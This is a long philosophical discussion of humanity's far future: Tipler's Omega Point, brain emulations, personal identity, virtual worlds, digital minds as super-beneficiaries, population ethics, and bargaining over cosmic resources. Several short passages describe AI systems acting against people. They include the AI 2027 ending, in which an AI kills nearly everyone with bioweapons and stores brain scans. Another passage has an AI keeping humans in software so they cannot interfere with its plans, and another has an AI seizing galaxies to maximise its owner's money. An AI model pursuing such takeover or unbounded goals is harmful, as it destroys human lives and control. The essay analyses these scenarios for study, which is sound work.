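Tipler argues that life will stop the acceleration of the universe's expansion. He attributes the acceleration to the excess of matter over antimatter, and predicts that our descendants will learn to convert matter entirely into energy, at first for fuel. This would remove the excess that causes the acceleration. The conversion would have to happen everywhere, including places our descendants can never reach, so he concludes that other civilisations must exist there and do the same.

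Nobody has shown that matter causes the acceleration or that anyone could destroy it in this way. Tipler expects this mainly because he thinks the laws of physics require life to survive to the end of time. That argument depends on his claim that a universe in which black holes evaporate completely would violate quantum mechanics, and he reports that many physicists, including Martin Rees, don't accept it.

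Even an Omega Point might not give people the resurrection they hope for. A civilisation that ran every possible mind would also create vast numbers of people who never lived, and versions of real people with false memories of dreadful lives. It would have no way to tell which minds matched people who had actually lived.

### Copies in storage

In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, humanity survives only as data. AI companies keep racing, and in 2030 their AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for future study or revival. The AI also makes humanlike creatures that sit in office-like settings all day, approving of whatever it does.

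Running the stored copies would take little energy by the standards of an advanced AI. At 10^18 operations a second each, 8 billion emulations would use about 23 million watts on a perfectly efficient computer, which is roughly one person's share of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If an AI left them switched off, the reason would be its goals rather than the energy needed to run them.

A stored scan can continue a person's life only if somebody runs it, and the scan's owner decides how. The owner could give the person a good life, run them for an hour to answer questions and then delete them, or run a thousand copies in different situations to see what each would do. People who hope to survive by being scanned therefore have to trust the owner for as long as the scan exists.

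### Would anyone be there?

An emulation might behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. Functionalists think this is impossible, because they define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes us wince and pull away. On this view, anything organised in the same way as a human brain would have the same experiences, whatever it was made of.

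On biological views, consciousness depends on physical processes in living tissue. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and saw no reason why a simulated brain should produce a mind. Vidal likewise argues that a purely digital universe, however realistic, would still be only a simulation.

Functionalists answer that simulating some things does reproduce them. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds. The storm example therefore can't settle whether a simulated mind would be conscious, because we don't know whether consciousness is more like rain or addition.

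A thought experiment by David Chalmers supports functionalism more directly. Surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did, until none are left, and you behave normally throughout. If consciousness needs living cells, it must either disappear suddenly when a particular neuron is replaced, or fade while you sincerely insist that colours look as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. A defender of the biological view can accept that it fades, because the chips preserve everything that produces your reports, so you would report no change whatever happened to your experience. This conclusion is strange, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

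Other views hold that consciousness depends on the hardware but doesn't require living tissue. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another. On this theory, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, even while running a perfect brain emulation, but a machine with physical parts connected like neurons could have as much as a brain. Builders who took the theory seriously could make such machines, but the table's population figures might then be far too high.

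Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an apparently successful emulation would be persuasive evidence that different materials can produce the same mental states. This seems too strong for consciousness. People who think emulations would be conscious and people who doubt it both expect an accurate emulation of a person to say that it is conscious, so hearing it say so shouldn't change either group's view much. A mistake in either direction would be very bad. If emulations feel nothing, a society that moved entirely into computers would have ended human experience without noticing. If they do feel, anyone who treats them as ordinary files may be torturing or killing people.

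### Would it be you?

Even if an emulation would be conscious, you might still doubt that it would be you, especially since the scan destroys your brain. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a machine that seems to offer a fast way to travel to Mars. It scans a traveller on Earth, destroys their body and builds an exact replica on Mars. An improved machine leaves the original alive, and the traveller can speak to the replica by video. The traveller then learns that the scanner has damaged their heart and that they will die within days. The replica now seems to be someone else, even though it is just as good a copy as before.

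Parfit concluded that we worry too much about identity. If the machine made two replicas, they could not both be the traveller, because they would be two different people. But each would have everything a single replica would have had, and it would be odd to count a double success as death. Parfit thought what matters in survival is that someone in the future has your memories, intentions and character because you had them. An emulation could provide this, so on his view being scanned and emulated would be about as good for a dying person as surviving in the ordinary way.

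People who believe that they are living animals, or that they have souls, will reject this. To them, an emulation is at best a kind of descendant who remembers their life very well. An experiment can't settle the disagreement, because the emulation will remember entering the scanning room and report that the procedure worked whichever view is right. Someone who is unsure would do well to put off a destructive scan until they are about to die anyway.

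Parfit's condition that the future person has your memories *because* you had them also separates scans from reconstructions. An emulation would remember your tenth birthday because the scan copied your memory of it. If a computer instead filled a gap in the records with a plausible party, that memory would not come from yours, even if the guess happened to be right. A person rebuilt from a diary would therefore continue the diarist's life only in the parts that the diary or some other record preserved.

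### Life in a world that someone else runs

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. While you floated in a tank, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not only feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

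Some of this reluctance may be attachment to the lives we have. If you learned that you had been in the machine since birth, and that your real body was a stranger's in a country you had never seen, you might well choose to stay. This suggests that our reaction to Nozick's offer reflects more than how much we value contact with reality, though it doesn't show that such contact is worthless.

Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that most virtual worlds would not be like Nozick's experience machine, where the plot is fixed in advance and the friends are illusions. In a shared virtual world, people choose what to do, the friends they make are other people, and the novels they write are real novels. Chalmers also holds that virtual objects are real objects made of data, so someone who knows they live in a virtual world has no false beliefs about its objects. He accepts that some people value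 natural surroundings, but notes that many people already live in mostly artificial places.

This answers much of Nozick's worry about doing things, at least if the other residents have minds, but it helps less with freedom. People on Earth can oppress each other, but they can't change the laws of nature. Whoever runs the computers could do that, pause the world for a century, or edit a resident's memories so that they never suspected anything. An AI that gave people a small share of its resources might even prefer to keep them in software, because people who couldn't act outside it could never interfere with the AI's plans.

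Vidal dismisses the idea that we might already live in a simulation by appealing to Leibniz's principle that two things sharing all their properties are the same thing. He says that if we could never tell a simulated universe from a real one, they are identical. But a simulated world differs from an ordinary one in at least one property, because it has an operator who can end it. This would be true even if the residents couldn't detect it, and it could matter to them more than anything they could detect.

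Residents could protect themselves by owning the hardware, keeping copies of their minds in several places, and having robots outside the simulation that obeyed only them. These measures would make a virtual world much more like an independent country. They would also require more resources than running on part of somebody else's computer, and people whom an AI had merely agreed to keep might not be in a position to demand such protections.

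### What a copy can't replace

Some preferences concern a particular thing, and a copy won't satisfy them. Suppose a community regards a mountain as sacred because of what happened there. A virtual mountain could look and feel the same, and so could a physical one in a habitat around another star, but those events didn't happen on either of them. If an AI replaced the original with an atom-for-atom copy, the community would lose what it cared about, even if no one found out.

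The details of the community's beliefs determine what would satisfy it. Some sites are sacred only if people keep visiting them, and a pilgrim who lived in a computer and visited in a robot body might or might not count. Others must be left alone, which rules out a tunnel under the mountain as well as a mine on top. Some traditions accept new material. Builders replace the main buildings of Japan's Ise shrine every 20 years with new ones on the plot next door, and worshippers still consider it the same shrine. An AI trying to respect such preferences would have to ask the people who held them, because it couldn't tell which kind of site it was dealing with just by examining it.

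If an AI spared Earth, it could keep the originals while giving up few resources. But the ageing Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, so a promise that pilgrims could climb the mountain for ever would require someone to shade the planet or move it.

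## How much does human experience count in the use of the universe?

Keeping a sacred mountain for its pilgrims takes land and sunlight. Whether this is a good use of them depends on how else they could be used. Almost everyone would keep the mountain if the alternative were empty desert, but some people would consider it a terrible waste if the same energy could support a trillion happy minds.

Total utilitarians have the clearest reason to give human experience no special weight. They judge a world by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in it, and a year of happiness counts the same whether a person, a dog or a computer program has it, if the program can feel anything. On this view, humans matter because they can be happy, and they have no further claim to the universe's resources. If another kind of mind could produce more happiness from the same energy, it should get the energy.

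### The most happiness per joule

Human-sized minds may not be the most efficient. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds ranging from insect-like programs to single systems with more computing power than all of humanity. Suppose, as an illustration, that a mind that costs c to run has a wellbeing of c^α. A budget of B can run B/c of these minds, so their total wellbeing is

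B × c^(α − 1).

If α is less than 1, total wellbeing grows as minds get smaller, so a utilitarian would build vast numbers of tiny ones. With α = 0.9, for example, minds that each use a billionth of the energy would produce about eight times as much wellbeing from the same total energy. If α is more than 1, a single giant mind is best. Human-sized minds are best only if something special happens near our size, such as a threshold below which nothing is conscious. Shulman and Bostrom find that coincidence a little suspicious.

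For a utilitarian who thinks pleasure is the only good, the best future would contain as much hedonium as possible, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure for the resources it uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the ideal arrangement could be as big as a planet or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube, running one brief experience of bliss.

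That bliss might be far more intense than any human pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but cannot gain as much from any single meal or mating. Natural selection therefore favored intense pains more than intense pleasures, and engineers designing a mind would not have to copy that imbalance. This is speculative, since nobody knows what in a brain makes one pleasure stronger than another.

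Many people find a universe full of hedonium repellent because nothing would happen in it. A defender can answer that hedonium would not feel bored, even if the idea of it bores us. But this assumes that a life lacks something only if whoever lives it would feel the lack, which critics deny. Utilitarians also have to decide whether duplicates count. If running the same experience a second time adds nothing, a galaxy of computers all running that experience is worth no more than one.

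### A thousand times the wellbeing

Robert Nozick challenged utilitarianism with an imaginary "utility monster", which gains more from anything people give up than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be like this, and call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". Such a mind might need fewer resources than a person, or think so fast that it fits thousands of years of experience into one year. Its designers could give it pleasures that never fade, or wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as that there be at least fourteen stars.

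Suppose a super-beneficiary gets 1,000 times as much wellbeing from each joule as a human does. A civilisation that gave all its energy to humans would then produce a thousandth of the wellbeing it could have produced by giving that energy to super-beneficiaries. Humans with all 4 × 10^20 reachable stars would have the same total wellbeing as super-beneficiaries with 4 × 10^17.

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, but it doesn't require very exotic minds. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. If each digital year also contained about eight times as much wellbeing as a human year, the ratio would be close to 1,000. Energy savings alone might be enough. A living body in a virtual world would need more than three million times as much power as an emulation running at 10^18 operations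 a second on a perfectly efficient computer. If the emulation ran at 10^22 operations a second, the ratio would be only about 340.

The 99.9 percent loss also depends on four premises: digital minds have wellbeing, energy is the scarce resource, wellbeing can be added up across individuals, and creating a happy being is as good as adding the same amount of happiness to an existing life. If super-beneficiaries produce k times as much value per joule as humans, and k is more than 1, a human-only allocation gives up a share of 1 − 1/k of the possible value. The table shows how this loss changes with the premises.

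| Premise | Value per joule, compared with humans | What a human-only allocation gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are conscious and reach the full ratio | 1,000 | 99.9 percent |
| They are cheaper to run but no happier | 120 | 99.2 percent |
| There is a 1 percent chance that they are conscious | 10 on average | 90 percent of the expected value |
| There is a 0.1 percent chance that they are conscious | 1 on average | Nothing |
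| Creating happy beings has no value | 0 | Nothing |

How the wellbeing is divided between lives can even reverse the result. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and subtracts value if it is below. Suppose this level is 10, a human life has a wellbeing of 100, and the same energy could support 20,000 short digital lives of 5 each. The digital lives contain 1,000 times as much wellbeing in total, but each is 5 below the critical level, so together they count as −100,000, while the human life counts as 90. The drawback of this view is that it can be bad to create beings who are glad to be alive.

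*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A single digital mind might benefit more than any human could, or digital minds might simply outnumber humans. The ease of copying digital minds supports only the second claim. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that many small claims shouldn't outweigh a large one. They might refuse to let a human starve so that a million programs could each run for another minute, but accept that one being with far more at stake than the human has a stronger claim.

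### Does anyone lose if new minds never exist?

On a strict person-affecting view, we have duties only to people who exist or will exist whatever we do, so we have no reason to create anyone, however happy they would be. Nobody misses out if super-beneficiaries are never created. If they would harm existing people by competing for resources, we would have a duty not to create them.

Shulman and Bostrom object that few people would accept the implications of the strict view. Climate policies affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Most people alive in 2200 under a careless policy would never have existed under a careful one, so the careless policy doesn't harm them. On the strict view, we would have no moral reason to prevent the damage on their behalf.

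Defenders can fall back on a weaker version that gives existing people extra weight without ignoring new ones. Others prefer an asymmetric view, on which it is bad to create someone with a miserable life but not good to create someone with a happy one. This matches what many people believe about having children, but its defenders have to explain why a possible person's misery counts when their joy doesn't. Anyone who holds this view would have strong reasons to prevent digital suffering, even if humans had to give up a great deal.

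Person-affecting views also allow existing people to become super-beneficiaries themselves. If all 8 billion of us became emulations that needed 10^22 operations a second at normal speed, and ran a thousand times faster, we would need about 29,000 watts each and less than a trillionth of the Sun's output in total. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has little use for other galaxies, unless those people will live for an extraordinarily long time.

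Once super-beneficiaries exist, person-affecting views no longer give humans priority, because the newcomers have interests like anyone else's. A government that paid every resident the same basic income could run out of money as digital minds copied themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying and argue that these need not be discriminatory, since governments would probably also limit human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

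### Favouring our own kind

Perhaps humans are entitled to put humans first. Most people think parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers in greater need, and states give more to poor citizens than to poorer foreigners. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to the human species.

People have also used arguments like this to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral status might be no better. A defender could say that a shared life justifies the preference, rather than shared biology, but then an AI that had worked beside us for years would have a stronger claim than a human stranger on another continent.

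A modest preference for humans would take very little from everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 0.01 percent of resources to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. A total utilitarian would count this as a loss of only about 0.01 percent of the possible value, while humans would get 4 × 10^16 stars, or about five million for each person alive today. Loyalty to our own kind is a much better reason to claim a share like this than to claim everything.

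### Friendship, knowledge and achievement

Pluralists can reject hedonium without favouring humans, because they think that friendship, knowledge, achievement and other goods make a life better even when they add no pleasure. A technologically mature civilisation could build minds in permanent bliss that knew nothing and loved nobody. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a pluralist might think a future full of these "happiness machines" had lost almost everything of value. A hedonist might think the same of a future full of scholars and friends, because its resources could have run happiness machines instead.

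Hedonists can object that the pluralist's list is arbitrary, and that nobody can say how much friendship a scientific discovery is worth. Pluralists can reply that hedonists have a similar problem when they compare the pleasure of a warm bath with that of a good joke.

Pluralism offers less reason to fill the universe with humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds with deeper friendships than ours, perfect moral motivation from birth, and the patience for far more elaborate projects. A pluralist has reason to want rich lives, but human lives may not be the richest possible.

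### What would be left for people to do

If achievement is part of a good life, people might lose something important even in a world where they had everything they asked for. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a "solved world", in which technology can do everything at least as well as people can. In what he calls shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work, and people fill their time with leisure, family and learning. In deep redundancy, many of those activities lose their practical purpose too. Nobody needs to exercise if a drug keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge directly into their brain, and a robot might be better than parents at raising their children.

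Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could still enjoy themselves, have experiences full of beauty and understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but the goal is to get it there with a club, and no robot can do that for them. Other purposes depend on relationships and traditions. For example, if your friend wants a song written by you, an AI can't meet that request for you, even by writing a better song.

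It would be a real loss if people were no longer needed. A surgeon who saves a life does something that matters a great deal to the patient, and a sceptic could say that games such as golf are a poor substitute because nobody needs the ball to go in the hole. But the loss would come from having fewer diseases to cure, and few people would want cancer to continue so that surgeons could feel useful.

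Golf, songs and family traditions would use a tiny part of one star's energy. If Bostrom is right that they could sustain a good life, people would not need many galaxies to have something worth doing.

### Leaving one value out

Pluralists also have to worry about leaving something off the list. *Complexity of value* compares human values to a phone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend. Eliezer Yudkowsky develops this idea in *Value is Fragile*, claiming that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail.

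Yudkowsky describes what might happen if a powerful mind had all but one of our values. Without boredom, it might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. If it valued the feelings that go with love and discovery but didn't care whether they were true, it would feel that it had found the perfect lover even though it had met no one. If it valued everything except conscious experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, although he isn't sure this is possible.

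Critics find this parochial, since beings unlike us might find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky answers that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he could never understand. His *In Praise of Boredom* says we might even want to befriend aliens who shared only a few of our qualities, most importantly sympathy, boredom and consciousness. But he doesn't expect a wonderful alien civilisation to appear unless something aims to create one. Wanting the future to be varied and surprising is itself a human value, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to share it.

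Competition might produce a kind of boredom anyway, because a mind that stopped exploring would fall behind its rivals. Yudkowsky thinks an efficient mind would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best thing it had found. This argument is most convincing for a mind without rivals. In a world that kept changing, exploration would stay useful, though a mind that explored only to win might not value novelty for its own sake.

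The argument may also prove more than Yudkowsky wants. People's values differ, and if one missing value can ruin the future, then a future designed around your neighbour's values might be almost worthless by your own.

### Why a good future might fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most futures that look good to us would miss most of the value we could have achieved. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well. They define a future as less than half as good as the best if a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction would be better. They admit it isn't intuitively obvious that a wonderful future could fail this test.

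Their main reason is that a rich and free society could make a serious mistake without noticing. It might treat conscious digital workers as property, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. Or it might give digital beings the vote and lose something distinctively human when they outnumbered everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, but they don't say which of these would be mistakes. They add that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid moral catastrophes such as slavery, which were often not obvious even to the victims.

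How much one mistake reduces a future's value depends on how the parts of a good future combine. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, and its value is the product of the scores. With five factors, the average value is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48, and only about 1.6 percent of futures are at least half as good as that. If value were the average of the scores instead, about 69 percent of futures would be at least half as good as one at the 99.9th percentile.

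The model therefore supports their conclusion only if doing badly on one factor spoils the others. In the model, very low scores are also as likely as very high ones. A civilisation that scored 0.9 on all five factors would have a future worth 0.59, so careful societies might do much better than the model's average.

For people with linear values, the size of the universe makes a near-best outcome even harder to reach. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling all of them might not be enough, because the best uses of a galaxy may be far better than other good ones. A civilisation that used every galaxy in ways 1 percent as good as the best would lose 99 percent of the possible value.

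The evidence that uses differ this much is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also cite Bertrand Russell's claim that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they doubt he meant it literally.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only an unusual kind of saturating values makes a great future easy to reach. Suppose that value levels off for the universe as a whole. If the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, everything humanity could add would cover only a tiny section of the value curve, and that section would be almost straight. The last galaxy we settled would add nearly as much value as the first, so the view would be linear in practice.

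Suppose instead that we count only the difference humanity makes, and that a utopia around one star achieves more than half of the maximum value. If goods and bads level off separately and at the same rate, one star's worth of misery is more than half as bad as possible. A future with that misery and happy societies around every other reachable star would then be less than half as good as possible.

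Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the limit would avoid this. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of equal joy and a utopia around one extra star would count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe, because without the extra star the same future would be no better than extinction.

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because engineers could tell when an aeroplane had crashed, while people in a mediocre future might be content and not realise it had fallen short.

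### Could an AI civilisation be worth having?

If human experience isn't the only thing of value, a civilisation of AI systems without humans might still be a good outcome. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on this question distinguished an AI whose experiences matter from one whose preferences we should want satisfied. An AI that can suffer deserves sympathy, but it might still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. Christiano thought its preferences would matter more in the long run, because they would determine what it did with everything else.

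Some people think of AI systems as humanity's children, and expect an AI civilisation to have some strange equivalent of art. Christiano replied that comparing them to companies is just as realistic. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing some equivalent of profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be good.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes this. It argues that such pessimism often comes from a stereotype of unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser with random or alien preferences, when AI systems that learned from human writing might be more like us. Most people aren't utilitarians either, so a total utilitarian can't assume that humans would use the stars much better than AIs would. This is a good reply to someone who cares only about total wellbeing, but it is less persuasive to a pluralist who thinks human values include things an AI would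 probably miss.

Christiano also described an unaligned AI that might make a good successor. In his thought experiment, people run a simulated Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then give it control of the real world. If civilisations in our position were generally willing to do this for each other, each would have a better chance that someone would carry on its hopes for the universe. However, people would have to judge whether the simulated beings were kind and would make the same offer to others. Repeating evolution might also create enormous numbers of suffering animals.

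Any deliberate handover would also be hard to reverse, whereas people who keep control of AI can still give way to a worthy successor later.

### Deferring to a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that insisting on human norms at all costs may be wrong. The cosmic host is his name for any beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be distant civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or people running our world as a simulation. He thinks a host probably exists because several independent theories would each imply one, including the theories that the universe is infinite and that we live in a simulation.

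If such beings have established norms, Bostrom thinks we have both selfish and moral reasons to respect them. They might treat us better if we cooperate. Morality might partly consist of such norms, or these beings might know more about right and wrong than a species with our "idiosyncratic evolutionary trajectory and troubled history". As newcomers, we might also owe them some consideration. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, a strong passenger shouldn't close it just because they can. We therefore have reason to build a superintelligence that will be a good neighbour, and shouldn't insist on whichever way of sharing influence seems fairest to us, since the existing rule might be one vote per person, per civilisation, or per joule of energy.

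Nobody knows what these norms are, or whether they exist. Bostrom's partial answer is to stay humble and build AI that could discover and follow them later. A deeper problem is that powerful beings might agree on something monstrous. Their agreement is evidence about morality only if they were trying to find out what is right, not just striking a convenient bargain. But if such norms help determine what is right or wrong, it is hard to say what would count as the host being mistaken.

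Bostrom suggests that the host could easily accommodate humans, because our values seem to saturate, meaning that extra resources matter less to us as we get more of them. He thinks we would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies. The paper is a draft, and he says it doesn't cover everything relevant to how humanity should act.

### Letting very large numbers decide

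Someone with linear values would give up a certain common-sense utopia for a small chance of something vastly better. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version of this gamble, the chance is 0.001 percent. If winning meant that every reachable star was used as well as the utopia uses its one star, the gamble would have roughly 4 × 10^15 times the expected value of the utopia. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to chase tiny chances of enormous value.

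Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose you are sure to win a prize and can make a series of trades. Each trade reduces your chance of winning by a tenth of a percent of its current value, but makes the prize ten billion times better. Every trade looks worthwhile, but after 10,000 of them your chance is about 0.005 percent. To avoid preferring that gamble to the sure prize, you must either refuse at least one trade, turning down a vastly better prize because of a slight extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better.

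Being unsure whether value is linear doesn't remove the problem, because you still have to put different moral theories on a common scale. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future under three equally likely theories. If extinction and the best feasible future are each assigned the same value under all three theories, the utopia's average value is 0.53, and it easily beats the 0.001 percent gamble.

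But setting the scale this way means that linear theories should have lost influence in the 1920s, when astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. In choices about things of a fixed size, these theories should then have counted for less than a billionth as much as before. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd, and think the most plausible alternatives give unbounded theories more influence.

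The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* makes the political objection that promises of astronomical future value become a reason to sacrifice the interests of people alive now. MacAskill says he doesn't claim that we should always maximise the good, whatever the sacrifice or the means, and he accepts special obligations to people in the present. His position rules out the most extreme demands but leaves open how much people alive now should give up.

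Even people willing to decide by calculation may not know which action is better. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this problem cluelessness and separates an easy form from a hard one. In the easy form, helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is born for centuries afterwards. We can ignore these effects because we have no reason to expect them to do more harm than good. Faster space settlement is a hard case because it might spread happy societies or enormous suffering. Both sides have serious arguments, and any exact probability seems arbitrary.

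MacAskill reports that many people who want to prevent suffering in the far future have concluded that they are clueless about how to do it. He aims instead for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and important decisions follow careful thought. Such a society could work out what a great future looks like, so we would not have to know now. This reduces the problem, but people would still need to know which present actions make viatopia more likely.

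The philosopher David Thorstad questions the numbers themselves. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that preventing extinction is enormously valuable only if humanity then survives for a very long time. Suppose each century of human life has a value of v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + ... = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20 percent a century, this is 4v. Removing all of this century's risk, but no later risk, would raise it to 5v. The gain, one century's worth of value, would be the same for any constant risk. On this model, then, removing this century's risk is no more valuable in a very dangerous world than in a safer one. Thorstad also criticises estimates that assume as many people will live as the universe could support, since future people may not want to have that many children.

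Longtermists usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall. If it fell to one in a million per century after this one, removing this century's 20 percent risk would be worth about 200,000 centuries. In the model, every century also has the same value, although a civilisation that settled other galaxies would produce far more value in later centuries. Thorstad thinks longtermists have given too little evidence that the risk will fall so far. Settling many stars might reduce the risk, because no single accident could destroy every settlement, but it would not help against an AI or an enemy that could follow people from star to star.

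## Could people with different values share the resources?

People may never agree whether a galaxy full of hedonium is better than one full of human cities, but they could each have their own galaxies. About 20 billion are within reach, and one would be enough for much of what people want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took every other reachable galaxy, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

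Both sides seem to give up little in this compromise. Beyond a certain point, extra resources add little by the majority's values, while the utilitarians value resources in proportion to their amount. Giving up the Milky Way would therefore lose the utilitarians only one 20-billionth of the total.

### How a bargain might divide the stars

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties should settle a bargain. Each side's gain is the difference between what it gets from a deal and what it would get without one. The rule selects the deal for which the product of the two gains is largest. If one side gains nothing from a deal, the product is zero, so that deal ranks below any deal that helps both. The units used to measure each side's gains don't affect the choice, because doubling all of one side's numbers doubles every product.

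Suppose party A has saturating values and gets x/(x + 0.0001) from a share x of all resources. Party B has linear values and gets 1 − x, and both get 0 without an agreement. Nash's rule then maximises

x(1 − x) / (x + 0.0001).

This is largest when x² + 0.0002x = 0.0001, which gives x ≈ 0.0099. A gets about 1 percent of the resources, and each side gets about 99 percent of what it would get from owning everything.

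| A's share | What A gets | What B gets | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.50 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 percent | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 percent | 0.9998 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The assumption that both sides get nothing without a deal favors A. Suppose B could win a war for the resources, but the fighting would destroy 1 percent of them and A would get nothing. The rule would then give A only about 0.09 percent of the resources, though this would still provide 90 percent of what A could want. But if B could take everything without loss, it would gain nothing from a deal and A would get nothing. People would be in A's position if a superintelligence that didn't care about them had already taken over.

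### Ordinary values nearby, linear values far away

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, describes how such a division might be laid out in space. Ordinary human values, such as wanting to raise children or enjoy the weekend, would get Earth and the space around it. Life would become stranger farther from Earth. People in one region might live for centuries, and people beyond them might have mechanical bodies or live in virtual worlds. The most distant galaxies would go to linear values, and might contain hedonium or something that nobody today would recognise as good.

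According to the essay, people with ordinary values and people with linear values want different resources. People with ordinary values favour physical originals over simulations, and places near Earth and the next few generations over more distant ones. People with linear values are mostly indifferent to these distinctions, and nearly all the resources are far away. In the essay's numerical example, each side starts with half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones. One side values all the nearby resources at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1, while the other side does the reverse, so each starts with 50.5 points. If they trade until each holds all the resources it values more, each has 100.

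The author gives this outcome a probability of about 5 percent, from four premises.

| Premise | Author's probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75 percent |
| Ordinary and linear values have similar influence when the division happens | 50 percent |
| They still want different resources at that point | 45 percent |
| The division lasts | 30 percent |

Multiplying the four figures is correct only if each was estimated assuming the premises above it are true. The author calls the calculation naive and, in reply to a critic, gave a range of 5 to 10 percent.

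The author is most confident about the first premise because trade, dictatorship and war all seem to lead to the same division of resources. Traders would sell resources they didn't care about. A dictator with both kinds of values would use each resource for whichever value it served best. In a war, each side would fight hardest for the resources it wanted most. One reader thought a war was more likely to end with one side owning everything. That seems right if either side is strong enough to win outright, since a victor with linear values could use Earth too.

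The two sides may not want different things, because some ordinary wants are comparative. People might compete for status by trying to own more stars than their neighbours. The author replies that people show off with expensive things, not heavy ones. Land near Earth would be scarce and costly, while distant galaxies would be cheap for their size. Competing for rank also uses up resources without raising the average rank, so the competitors would have a reason to agree to stop. These replies suggest that a race for galaxies is less likely, but they don't apply to someone who wants more stars than a rival just for the sake of having more.

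People could also accidentally turn a modest want into an unlimited one. Someone might tell an AI to make them as much money as possible, and the AI would compete for galaxies that its owner had no use for.

Reflection might change ordinary values too. Physics doesn't single out any place as "here", and people who thought about this for long enough might stop caring so much about what is close to home. People who lived and worked with AI systems might come to value minds of every kind, wherever they were. If this happened after the resources were divided, the people who had kept only Earth's surroundings would have given up the rest of the universe for almost nothing in return. If it happened before, the two sides would compete for the same galaxies. Some people might refuse to reflect in ways that could disturb their attachments to family and home. They would then go on caring mostly about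 what is nearby, as the division assumes, but would never find out what they would have wanted after reflecting.

Some disputes are about a single place, and having more galaxies to share would not resolve them. For example, some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

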